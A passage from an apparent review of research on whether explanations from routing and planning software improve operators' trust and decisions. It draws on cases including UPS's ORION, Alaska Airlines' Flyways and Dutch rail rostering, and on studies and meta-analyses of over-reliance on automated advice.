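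Whether the extra time matters depends on how long the officer has to decide. Two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each close at half a nautical mile a minute, so an officer who sees the plan when they are six miles apart has up to 12 minutes before they meet. In a narrow channel, the officer may have only a minute or two.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, found less consistent benefits in a ship simulator. They tested several layers of labels, diagrams and simulated manoeuvres on nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next. However, the layers did not improve every aspect of situation awareness, and participants tended to make decisions passively. This is worrying if the officer is there to catch the system's mistakes, because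 an officer who understands a proposed turn may still not question it.

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) have since turned to contrastive explanations, which compare a ship's manoeuvre with an alternative, because, they argue, people will have to supervise these systems for the foreseeable future. An officer who would have slowed down instead of turning could find such a comparison more useful than more detail about the turn.

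### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people different kinds of information and measured different things:

| Study | Participants | Time available | Stated trust | Behaviour or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadler and colleagues | 12 airline pilots | Short | Rose | Less checking; no significant change in acceptance |
| Ho and colleagues | 12 airline pilots | No limit | Rose | Safety ratings closer to the planner's; no significant change in rankings |
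| Liu, Marriott and colleagues, feedback | 28 people, mainly students and researchers | No limit reported; people took nearly 100 seconds per problem on average | Rose for the poor solver | Harder to tell good from poor |
| Liu, Marriott and colleagues, interaction | 30 people, including students and researchers | Up to five minutes per problem | Rose for the good solver, fell for the medium one | Easier to tell good from medium |
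| van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators | Time taken was an outcome | Not measured | Better understanding, but slower |

Stated trust is probably easier to change than acceptance. NASA asked pilots in questionnaires whether they would feel comfortable relying on the planner in future, which is an easier commitment than sending an aircraft to a particular runway. Each pilot also used all three levels and could see which one provided the most information, so some of the rise in trust may only mean that pilots liked the fuller display.

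The content of an explanation probably matters more than the amount. An explanation can help people judge how much to trust a plan only if it looks different when the plan is bad. NASA's percentage varied with the risk of each landing, and pilots adjusted how much they searched. Changing an electrician's route exposed weaknesses in a poor plan. But the Monash chart looked much the same for good and poor plans, and the truck bots' descriptions were identical for both.

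An explanation may also help more when operators can't work out the answer themselves. MAHALO's controllers probably could, but NASA's pilots had six aircraft to divert and no easy way to calculate the chance of a successful landing. The percentage gave them that estimate, whereas the reasons mostly repeated facts about the weather and runway that they could look up.

All the pilots in the untimed experiment wanted those reasons, but pilots with six aircraft waiting made little use of them. Time pressure could explain the difference, though the comparison is loose because one experiment recorded what pilots did and the other asked what they preferred.

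Differences in expertise are a less convincing explanation. Of the 13 people who trusted the poor solver more than the good one after seeing the feedback, six were familiar with optimisation or vehicle routing. But these six were not working dispatchers, and they lost nothing by trusting the wrong solver. A dispatcher sending out real electricians on a plan 30% longer than necessary would eventually see the higher fuel bill, and would have more reason to question the falling line.

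## What brought UPS drivers and other operators to use a planner?

Most experiments on explanation give people a planner for an hour or two, whereas UPS, the American parcel company, had to get 55,000 drivers to use one every working day. Its planner, ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), chooses the order in which each driver visits customers that day. UPS explained ORION to its staff, but it also rewrote the software, demonstrated it, retrained drivers, changed how it judged them and put pressure on those who ignored ORION's routes. Alaska Airlines and the Dutch railways used different mixtures of persuasion and pressure.

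### Routes that nobody could drive

Before ORION, UPS drivers worked from a "base route", a fixed path through every street in their area. It usually served businesses early in the day, and UPS loaded the vans in roughly the same order so that the next parcel was easy to find. Not every street had a delivery every day, so drivers learned to adjust the path to suit the day's parcels.

*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written by five UPS employees, describes how the company tried to improve on this. The first version of the software looked for the cheapest order of stops that met every promised delivery time. It did well in the laboratory, but a team that spent several months following its routes in a car concluded that drivers would not be able to use them. UPS halted the tests and gave the project 12 months to succeed or be shut down.

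The software had not accounted for how UPS loaded the vans, so drivers would have had to search for parcels. The order of stops changed from day to day, and some businesses that expected early deliveries would have received them near the end of the day. The maps also contained wrong locations, distances and travel times. The project's own testers, not distrustful drivers, rejected these routes.

### A price for leaving the usual order

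The team then spent months building routes by hand, starting with a single route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, to find out what made a route usable. They decided to keep the base route but let the software depart from it at a price. From past deliveries, they worked out the earliest and latest place that each customer normally took in the day's order. If a customer's place in a new route is *D*, and the usual places run from *L* to *U*, the penalty is:

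penalty = *a* × max(0, *L* − *D*) + *b* × max(0, *D* − *U*)

In words, a customer inside the usual range adds nothing, while one outside it adds *a* for every place too early or *b* for every place too late. ORION looks for a route that keeps this total low:

total cost = travel + waiting + penalties for late deliveries + penalties for unusual places

As an invented example, suppose a customer normally comes between third and tenth on a route, and each place too late adds a $0.50 penalty. Moving that customer to 14th adds $2, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than $2 elsewhere. ORION can therefore suggest a very unfamiliar route if the saving is large enough, whereas Dieter and colleagues' proposal sets a fixed limit on how far a route may stray from drivers' habits.

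UPS's planning staff can also change the ranges, for example to keep closer to the base route at Christmas, when the vans are full. The team added further penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, both of which UPS trains its drivers to avoid.

In October 2007, the team took the vice president of industrial engineering on a simulated delivery round. He stopped halfway to ask whether UPS had spent years telling drivers "to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it".

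### From 21 drivers to 55,000

UPS first tried ORION on every route at one depot in York, Pennsylvania. Overall results did not improve until the team had corrected the company's data and maps and trained the drivers and managers. The number of drivers using the system then grew slowly for several years:

| Year | Drivers using ORION |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 21 |
| 2010 | 268 |
| 2012 | 1,697 |
| 2013 | 7,150 |
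| 2014 | 20,094 |
| 2015 | 38,456 |
| 2016 (expected by year end) | 55,000 |

Jack Levis, who led the project, told Chiappinelli in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation* that deploying the system took about twice the effort of building it. By the end, 700 people were working full time on the rollout, with another 100 supporting them. Preparing a route took one person about six days, down from an early estimate of 17. Six days for each of 55,000 routes comes to about 1,300 person-years, assuming 250 working days a year.

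UPS put the total cost of ORION at $295 million and the savings up to December 2015 at $320 million. Once every driver was using it, UPS expected to save $300 million to $400 million and 100 million miles a year. The mileage saving is about 7.3 miles per driver per working day, or 6% of a 118-mile round. The number of parcels changes so much from day to day that many drivers probably wouldn't notice a saving of this size unless someone showed them.

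### Showing drivers the result

According to Rosenbush and Stevens (2015), in *At UPS, the Algorithm Is the Driver*, the trainers spent the first day correcting maps with the driver's help and the third driving the route themselves in a rental car. On the fourth and fifth days they rode with the driver and tried to find out what ORION was getting wrong. They made more corrections and rode along again on the sixth.

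Every driver had to take two simulated ORION rides in the van before UPS required them to follow the new routes. A ride lets drivers judge the plan on streets they know and see whether coming back later to a house they just passed saves time. But the trainers were also fixing the plan as they went, so if a driver's opinion improved during the week, it may have been because the route got better.

One trainer, who had been a driver for 12 years, wrote to Holland and colleagues that this experience had helped to win over drivers, who "can't argue with the results". The letter is an enthusiast's account, but it suggests that drivers considered both the figures and who was presenting them.

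Many UPS managers doubted that anyone could improve on existing routes, so the company made a computer game for them. The player chose the next customer, and the software found the best way to complete the round from there and reported the total cost. Players who thought they could do better could undo the choice and try another. The game essentially gave them a contrastive explanation. Holland and colleagues say it helped managers see that better routes were possible, but they don't report how often players beat the software.

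### Explaining the route and hiding the algorithm

Planners and trainers could press a key to send a route to the operations research specialists behind the algorithm and ask why ORION had done something. The specialists analysed the route with purpose-built tools and replied, and this work sometimes led them to improve the algorithm or correct its data.

This service depended on experts being available to answer questions. HERE Technologies, a routing software company, is trying to automate such answers. FreightWaves' *How HERE boosts AI route optimization with a reasoning layer* describes a 2026 prototype designed to answer questions such as why two lorries are going down the same street on the same day. HERE expected to begin closed testing later that year.

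UPS hid ORION's complexity from its users. Human planners saw simple screens with familiar terms and could adjust a few settings, such as how much spare time to leave before a delivery deadline. Holland and colleagues did not want to intimidate users, few of whom had any training in operations research. UPS also keeps the details of the algorithm secret.

BSR's *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a case study based on interviews with UPS staff, seems to contradict this. It reports that the team took special care to make every aspect of the system easy for drivers to understand. Both accounts can be true if "understand" means knowing why ORION skips a house in the morning, rather than how it searches through thousands of routes. As drivers came to trust ORION's recommendations, the team added even less intuitive improvements. By then, drivers were apparently relying on ORION's record and no longer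 needed to know the reason for every stop.

Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that planners could see a map and arrival times, while drivers' handheld computers showed only the order of stops during the working day. Drivers could preview their routes and learn more about the algorithm at kiosks in the depot. UPS has not published how many drivers used the kiosks, or whether those who did followed more of ORION's routes.

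UPS created a certification programme and nearly 90 videos for the trainers, each video up to four minutes long. These made the training more consistent, but again there are no figures to separate their effect on drivers from that of the rides.

### Measuring obedience

Early in the rollout, performance dropped significantly at some sites once the trainers had left. BSR attributes this to managers who still compared each driver's results with that driver's past results. A driver who had beaten last month's figures looked successful even if ORION's route would have been much shorter.

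UPS therefore began to compare drivers with ORION's plan. Levis told Chiappinelli that the company assessed drivers on what they could control, such as whether they kept the map up to date and whether they followed the plan or overrode it. It did not assess them on money saved, which depends heavily on the day's parcels. This is fairer to a driver with a difficult round, but a sensible override counts against the driver as much as a careless one.

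According to Rosenbush and Stevens, drivers could choose their old order of stops instead of ORION's, but they had to explain why. *Meet ORION* (2014), by Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group within the drivers' union, describes stronger pressure. It reports that UPS set drivers a target of following 85% of the planned sequence, and that managers called in and harassed those who fell short or drove more miles than ORION had projected. If the target counts stops, a driver with 140 could take 21 out of order.

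A UPS spokeswoman told Rosenbush and Stevens that drivers were supposed to use their own judgement, and that ORION did not direct them to break safety rules. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can tell drivers to use their judgement while setting targets that discourage it. TDU campaigns against management and hears from drivers with complaints, so its reports can't establish how common the harassment was.

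The group advised drivers who received senseless instructions to report the problem to management, then follow the instructions and write "directed by sup" in their records. A driver who did this would score well for following ORION even if they didn't trust it at all.

### What drivers made of it

Some drivers welcomed the help. Nafis Muhammad, a driver in New Jersey, had struggled to plan his rounds when he was new. In Marketplace's *UPS is betting big on software this holiday season* (2016), he said that ORION made the job "ten times easier". Tim Ahn, a driver for 20 years, told Rosenbush and Stevens that ORION had him do things in the morning that he wouldn't have thought of and that saved miles later.

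Another driver said the software was illogical and had added miles to his urban round, while a colleague in the country saved more than 20 miles a day. He said the extra miles came when UPS combined routes to reduce their number. The driver and the company can both be right about mileage, because combining routes can lengthen each driver's round while reducing the total. If a depot replaces ten rounds of 60 miles with nine of 63, for example, each remaining driver goes three miles further, but the depot saves 33 miles a day.

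The most detailed complaints concern ORION's inputs. *Mistakes to look for in Orion*, an undated guide written for fellow drivers, says that the map gave most rural roads a speed of 25 mph. ORION would then avoid a road that the driver knew was fast, because it allowed 12 minutes for five miles that a driver who could safely do 50 would cover in six. Other map errors sent drivers through locked gates, or placed a home delivery at the customer's workplace because a previous driver used to hand over parcels there.

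The guide tells drivers how to find these mistakes on the depot's ORION computer, which displays each road's speed and the path between two stops. Explanation is useful here because it helps drivers correct the plan. It could later raise trust, but only because the plan had become more trustworthy.

The guide also recommends that, if ORION keeps mixing up streets that are easier to serve in the usual order, drivers consider having those streets marked as one-way on its map. This largely forces the software to restore the usual order. The company's records would then show the driver following ORION, even though the driver had determined the order. The restored order may well be better, since the guide claims that the mixing often saves no miles and leaves drivers digging through the load. But the false markings could spoil later plans.

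### What deserves credit for the savings?

UPS estimated ORION's benefits by comparing depots before and after they adopted it. A finance group outside the project but within UPS verified the estimates. Holland and colleagues report no comparison group. About 48,000 drivers were still waiting for ORION in 2013, so UPS could have chosen at random which depots got it next and compared them with the depots still waiting.

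Without such a comparison, it is hard to know what produced the savings. Each depot received corrected maps, driver retraining and new performance measures along with the algorithm. Its planners also learned to divide parcels among vans better, which brought further gains in the second year. ORION made those gains possible, but they aren't evidence that drivers had accepted better routes.

The rule for when training teams could leave a depot may also have made early results look better than they were. Teams stayed until the depot had shown a set improvement for at least two weeks. Because results vary by chance, a team that waited long enough might see two good weeks even if the lasting improvement was smaller than the target. This, as well as the old measures, could partly explain the drop in performance after some teams left.

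ORION probably still saved UPS a great deal, because the company kept expanding an expensive system after years of looking at its own fuel and mileage. The evidence that explanation helped is much weaker, because UPS used every method at once and published nothing on what happened where one of them was missing. The best available clue is the drop in use after the trainers left, which suggests that rides and training did not secure lasting use without changes in how managers judged drivers.

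Holland and colleagues acknowledge that ORION misses things a person would easily notice, that some drivers can do better than it does, and that a small percentage of drivers and managers still dislike it. They don't say whether the drivers who do better are the ones who dislike it. If they are, getting them to follow ORION more closely would make the company's routes worse.

### ORION since 2016

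The original ORION could not change a route after the driver left the depot, so a closed road or a late pickup made the plan outdated. UPS later added "dynamic optimization", which recalculates routes during the day as traffic and orders change. Supply Chain Dive reported that by mid-2021, 97% of the vans with ORION had the upgrade, which also gives turn-by-turn directions. It had cut routes by two to four miles per driver, on top of the eight miles saved by the original system.

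The 97% measures how widely UPS had installed the upgrade and doesn't show whether drivers followed it closely. In June 2026 UPS described a future network with AI built into planning, routing and execution, but it does not appear to have published how often its drivers now depart from the plan.

### Dispatchers who accepted a third of the advice

Alaska Airlines took a gentler approach with Flyways, a system that suggests routes to flight dispatchers, who normally choose from a short list of ready-made routes. Flyways predicts the weather and the positions of other aircraft, and suggests a new route when it estimates that the route would save fuel. The dispatcher decides whether to use it.

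Alaska Airlines tested Flyways for six months in 2020. According to World Airline News' *Alaska Airlines and Airspace Intelligence announce first of its kind partnership* (2021), the software found a possible improvement for 64% of the airline's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. So about 20% of mainline flights used a route that Flyways had suggested.

This is far below UPS's 85% target, but the two figures measure different things. UPS drivers get credit for every stop where ORION's order matches what they would have done anyway. Alaska's figure counts only the flights for which Flyways suggested a change. Including the 36% of flights for which it found no improvement, about 56% departed on a route that Flyways either suggested or could not improve.

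Kahn (2021), in *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time*, reports some of the reasons dispatchers refuse routes suggested by Flyways. Flyways might send an aircraft towards a storm because it predicts that the storm will have cleared, but the dispatcher prefers not to take the chance. Dispatchers also know that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours certain routes and may turn down others.

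Suggested routes were about 5.3 minutes faster on average. If the accepted routes matched that average, they saved roughly a minute per flight across the whole schedule. Accepting every suggestion would not necessarily have saved three times as much, because dispatchers presumably turned down the riskier and less practical ones. Nobody has published a comparison of what the refused routes would have achieved.

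Explanation was part of Flyways' design. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads the company that makes it, told Kahn that its separate modules make it relatively easy to show why it recommends a route. He thought showing the reasons mattered for trust and for helping dispatchers decide when not to follow the advice. Aerospace America reports that when dispatchers dismiss a suggestion, the software also prompts them for a reason and uses the answer to improve.

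Alaska expected dispatchers to accept more suggestions as they got used to the system. But they were still accepting around 30% after the airline formally adopted it in March 2021, according to Popular Science's *This change shaved 5.3 minutes off flight times*. That figure is from only a few months later, and the airline doesn't seem to have published an acceptance rate since.

The fuel savings give a rough idea of whether acceptance rose after the trial. The trial saved 480,000 gallons in six months, when the pandemic had cut the number of flights. Alaska Airlines later reported savings of 1.2 million gallons in a year, with possible improvements on 55% of flights. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) gives a current figure of roughly a million gallons a year. That is about what the trial would have saved over a full year, even though the airline now flies much more.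 A large rise in acceptance is therefore unlikely, unless each accepted route now saves less.

Rose also reports that Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours a year. At the fuel burn rate in Kang's data on another airline, a million gallons would last about 1,200 hours, or 71,000 minutes, so the airline may have meant minutes.

Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's operations centre, told Rose that dispatchers were sceptical at first. He said it took a while to convince them that Flyways was an aid and would not "run rogue", but they accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results. This is a manager's account, and it concerns the system as a whole, not individual suggestions. Delta and United now use Flyways too, and the FAA has given its maker an $875 million contract to help organise air traffic across the country.

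### Dutch train crews who changed the rules

The Dutch railways first tried to impose computer-planned rosters on their staff. In 2001 the passenger operator NS Reizigers used software called TURNI to plan new rosters for its 6,500 drivers and conductors. Crews would work on fewer lines and normally change trains only at their meal break, so that one late train was less likely to delay another. Staff called the rosters "Church Circles" because they felt they would be going round and round the village church.

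*Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2004) reports that crews became unhappy with the plan, and less willing to accept it, when they learned its details early in 2001. The unions had taken part in the preparations, and there had seemed to be no obstacles.

They objected to monotonous work and to conductors at a few depots having to deal with most of the aggressive passengers. Some staff also suspected that management secretly wanted to prepare unprofitable lines for privatisation. These objections were about the plan's goals and who would be worse off under it, not about how TURNI had built the rosters.

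Strikes brought trains to a standstill in April. Eurofound's *New agreement reached at Dutch railways* (2001) describes the deal that followed. The rosters would start in June as planned, but the works council, which represents employees, could design an alternative that cost no more. If management refused it, an arbitrator would decide. The largest rail union rejected the deal, and NS introduced the rosters anyway. Eurofound reported soon afterwards that NS had already been forced to amend them because it was short of equipment and staff, with many employees absent.

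The works council hired consultants, who held discussions with 700 employees. It then brought together 300 randomly selected staff in four groups for a series of two-day conferences. Their preferences became settings in TURNI, the same software that had produced the hated rosters. Planners ran it hundreds of times and took the results back to the conferences, where staff could see how each idea would affect costs, delays and variety.

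One new rule limited repetition. For each duty, meaning one person's work for a day, the planners calculated:

repetition = number of routes worked ÷ number of different routes worked

Someone who works eight routes in a day, going back and forth on two lines, scores 8 ÷ 2 = 4. With four different lines, the score would be 2. The average over all duties had to stay below 2.7, and each depot's average below 3. Other rules spread the pleasant work and the lines with aggressive passengers more evenly among depots. Crews from The Hague had done all the work on one troublesome line, and other depots now took a share.

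The works council chose this plan, called "Sharing Sweet and Sour", in May 2002, and it took effect that December after negotiations with management. TURNI's calculations served as explanations throughout, and staff could also use them to change the plan's goals. UPS drivers could report a wrong speed limit but had much less say in what counted as a good route.

The new rules still allowed savings. The amount of work in the 2004 timetable rose by 3.2%, but the first version of the new plan required only 1.2% more duties, a saving of about 2%, or over $7 million a year. Management then gave up part of this saving to make the rosters more acceptable, leaving $4.8 million.

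Abbink and colleagues believe that participation and calculation together ended the conflict. They included railway staff and people connected with the firms that supplied the software and advice, so they were not neutral observers. The 2001 agreement also promised better employment conditions, which may have helped calm the dispute. Punctuality rose from about 80% to 85%, but the railway was also getting more reliable trains and better-maintained track at the time.

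Traffic controllers were less pleased with the new rosters, because the more varied duties that crews had asked for were harder to restore after a serious disruption to the timetable.

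## Can an explanation make operators trust a plan too much?

An explanation that persuades operators to follow more plans may also persuade them to follow bad ones. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means accepting advice that is wrong, or worse than what the operator would have done alone. UPS judged its drivers partly by how closely they followed the planned route, and Alaska Airlines reported how many suggested routes its dispatchers accepted, but neither figure measures how often the operators were right to accept the plan.

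### A hundred plans

Suppose a planner gives an operator 100 plans, of which 80 are better than the operator's own and 20 are worse. The operator should accept the 80 and reject the 20, but can't tell them apart and accepts 70% of each. The table compares this with the results of two different explanations and with accepting every plan.

| | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Total accepted | Right decisions |
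|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 | 62 |
| Explanation that makes every plan more convincing | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 74 |
| Explanation that helps to expose bad plans | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 | 86 |
| Accepting everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |

The convincing explanation raises the number of right decisions from 62 to 74, although the operator is no better at spotting a bad plan. It helps only because most of the plans are good. If the operator accepts the same fraction *a* of both kinds, then:

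right decisions = 80*a* + 20(1 − *a*) = 20 + 60*a*

This can never exceed 80, the score for accepting everything. To do better, the operator has to be able to tell good plans from bad ones.

Acceptance alone is therefore a poor measure of an explanation. A company that looked only at the acceptance rate would prefer the explanation with 90% acceptance to the one with 78%, and would get 12 more wrong decisions per 100 plans. The same acceptance rate can also come from very different decisions. An operator who accepted 78% of each kind of plan would be right about 67 times, compared with 86 in the table.

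Counting right decisions also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Compared with no explanation, the convincing explanation leads the operator to accept 16 more good plans and four more bad ones. If each good plan saves ten minutes and each bad one loses an hour, the operator gains 160 minutes and loses 240. Because the operator accepts four extra good plans for each extra bad one, the explanation does harm whenever a bad plan loses more than four times as much time as a good one saves.

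### How explanations reassure people

An explanation can make a planner seem competent whether or not the plan is good. The descriptions in the truck dispatch experiment could have had this effect, since they were the same for good and bad plans.

An explanation can also replace the operator's own check. A dispatcher who would normally open the forecast for an alternate airport may instead read the planner's statement that the weather there is good. This saves time and does no harm if the statement is correct. But if the planner is using an old forecast, its explanation will repeat the error, and the dispatcher will not have opened the forecast that would have revealed it.

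*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment that measured acceptance of good and bad advice separately. For each mission, the 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles based on journey time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Software recommended one vehicle and was wrong a quarter of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with one that also showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores.

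With the fuller display, the students accepted about 91% of the correct recommendations, up from 86%. They also decided about a second faster and trusted the software slightly more. But they rejected almost the same share of the wrong recommendations with either display (72% and 73%).

This is surprising because the fuller display contained clues to the software's mistakes. If the software did not account for rain, for instance, its chart had no rain symbol. Students may not have looked closely enough to notice such omissions. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors of the same kind, so finding an error didn't prove that the advice was wrong.

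Other experiments with similar tasks have had worse results. The same paper cites Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), who found that people rejected wrong advice less often when they had more information about the software's reasoning.

### What the pooled studies show

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that explanations raise trust a little. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied considerably between studies, and the correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

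Whether explanations appear to improve performance depends on the comparison. People who receive advice with an explanation usually do better than people who receive no advice, but the advice itself could account for this. It is more useful to compare advice with an explanation to the same advice without one.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) analyzed nine articles and found that AI advice with explanations was better than no advice, but found no added benefit over advice alone. Haag (2026) made the same comparisons with 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Explanations added a small gain over unexplained advice, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants.

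Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that show which inputs mattered, those that show what would have to change, and those that give similar examples.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, which is closer to control-room work, is also inconclusive. It combined ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. Ten studies are too few to rule out a benefit, and several narrative reviews report that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down.

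The largest and most recent analysis offers some evidence that explanations help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which yielded 1,955 measured effects. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation (*g* = 0.53), and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

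The explanations may not have caused the larger gain, because the experiments that included them may also have used better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. They also measured the gain against people who had no AI, so the result can't replace a direct test of explained against unexplained advice.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, from 171 effects). The 100 plans show how both findings can be true. An operator who rejected every plan would be right 20 times, and one who accepted every plan would be right 80 times. An operator who gets 62 or 74 right does much better than without the planner, but worse than the planner would do unsupervised. The operator and planner together get more than 80 right only with the explanation that exposes bad plans.

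### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

One well-studied kind of explanation is the saliency map, often drawn as a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's decision. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of these maps. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no effect or made it worse.

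The results depended on people's task. Any benefit from explanations usually came when the AI was right if people had to judge the image themselves, but when it was wrong if they had to judge the AI, for example by predicting whether it would make a mistake. Operators normally concentrate on the traffic, which is more like judging the image. If the same pattern holds for them, explanations will mostly help them accept good plans, as they did for the students choosing vehicles.

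*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two of the clearest successes. In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. All saw a score from an AI system and a picture of a faultless product. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of where the defect might be.

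Workers with only the score averaged 88.6% accuracy, with faulty and faultless products weighted equally. Those with the heat map averaged 96.3%, slightly better than the AI alone (95.6%), and took no longer. They accepted more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones.

In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their accuracy also rose, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the heat map made them less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The table compares both results with the students'. Its last column applies each group's acceptance rates to 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are correct.

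| Without → with the explanation | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students choosing vehicles | 86% → 91% | 28% → 27% | 83 → 87 |
| Factory workers | 94% → 99% | 14% → 3% | 92 → 98 |
| Radiologists | 72% → 82% | 42% → 49% | 69 → 76 |

All three groups made better decisions overall, but only the factory workers became much better at catching mistakes. The radiologists relied more on wrong advice but still improved, because they had been rejecting so much good advice.

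The difference probably comes from how easily each group could check the highlighted area. A factory worker could compare it with the picture of the faultless product and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist had no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison, and a faint shadow may look more like a lesion once a heat map has drawn attention to it. Senoner and colleagues did not test this explanation.

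### Does explanation cause over-reliance or reduce it?

Several experiments before 2022 found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Others found no change in over-reliance. Some researchers concluded that people avoid mental effort and treat the mere presence of an explanation as a reason to trust the system.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, a participant answering a question about a passage might receive a written argument for the AI's answer but still have to read the passage to check the argument.

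They tested their idea on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line showing the AI's path. If the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the line made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the suggested exit. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size by hand.

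Other participants received the same path as a written list of turns ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They over-relied about as much as people with no explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. In the largest mazes, people over-relied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

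The two sets of results are compatible if an explanation can change both the effort of checking and how necessary a check seems. Checking a plan is worthwhile when:

chance that the plan is bad × cost of accepting a bad plan > cost of checking

Suppose a depot manager believes that one plan in five is bad, and that sending out a bad one wastes 30 minutes. A check that always finds the problem saves an average of six minutes per plan. If the check takes ten minutes, the manager should skip it. If a map that marks the late deliveries cuts the check to two minutes, the manager should check every plan, and over-reliance will fall.

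But suppose the same map looks so professional that the manager thinks only one plan in 20 is bad. The expected saving from checking drops to 1.5 minutes, so even the two-minute check no longer seems worth doing. The explanation has made over-reliance more likely, even though it made checking easier.

The experiments that reduced over-reliance therefore tended to have a hard task, an explanation that was quick to check, and errors that were easy to see. A route drawn on a map can meet these conditions for a driver who knows which roads are closed. A list of 120 stops is more like the written turns, because the driver would have to reconstruct the route to find an error.

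### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also try to make people think for themselves before they see the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did this, for example by making participants wait for the AI's answer. Participants relied on the AI too much less often, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, so their overall performance did not improve. In the 100-plan example, an operator who accepted 60% of both the bad and the good plans, instead of 70%, would accept two fewer bad plans and eight fewer good ones.

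Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had more success by giving people information about the situation (*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, 2023). Participants recruited online decided whether a probe should try to land on Mars. Some first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the weather and the probe's angle of entry. Everyone then judged the proposed trajectory, saw the software's recommendation and made a final decision.

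In an experiment with 90 people, the software was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. Participants who saw information about the situation were significantly less likely to agree with the software when it was wrong. They reported more mental effort, but their trust in it did not differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the improvement in their decisions.

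Srivastava and colleagues present this as a benefit of showing the situation before the advice, but the comparison group never saw that information, including the weather that caused the software to fail. The experiment shows that people need relevant facts to catch an error, but it didn't test whether the order matters. To test that, an airline could show all its dispatchers the same forecast, some before the recommended route and some after it.

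Showing people the software's confidence has had mixed results. About half the students choosing vehicles also saw its advice labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice labelled somewhat confident, but only 64% of the wrong advice labelled highly confident. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and overall these students did no better than those who saw no label.

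*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an earlier experiment on icing by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which seeing the system's current confidence did make pilots less likely to follow wrong advice. But the system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. The students' software was still right 60% of the time when it was less confident, which made the label much less useful.

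### How far this applies to transport

Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of work. Haag covers tasks in which people choose among fixed answers, which is similar to accepting or rejecting an advisory but not to building a route. Vaccaro and colleagues include only generative AI, which would exclude conventional planners such as ORION or ARS. They also found that people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants, so professionals may respond differently.

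Transport operators may also start out less trusting than participants in over-reliance experiments, who often accept too much advice. Many dispatchers and drivers reject plans that would have saved fuel or time. An explanation that only makes plans more convincing could improve these operators' decisions, as the second row of the 100-plan table shows, but it would be much riskier where a single bad plan can cause an accident.

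Mistakes are also far more common in these experiments than they should be in a working planner. The software was wrong in 20% of the mazes, 25% of the vehicle missions and 40% of the landings in the second Mars experiment. People have less reason to check a system that rarely fails. Gegoff and colleagues (2023), cited in the vehicle study, found that transparency helped people reject wrong advice from less reliable software but did not eliminate their over-reliance on more reliable software. If this holds for transport, explanations will be least helpful for catching errors in the planners that operators trust most.

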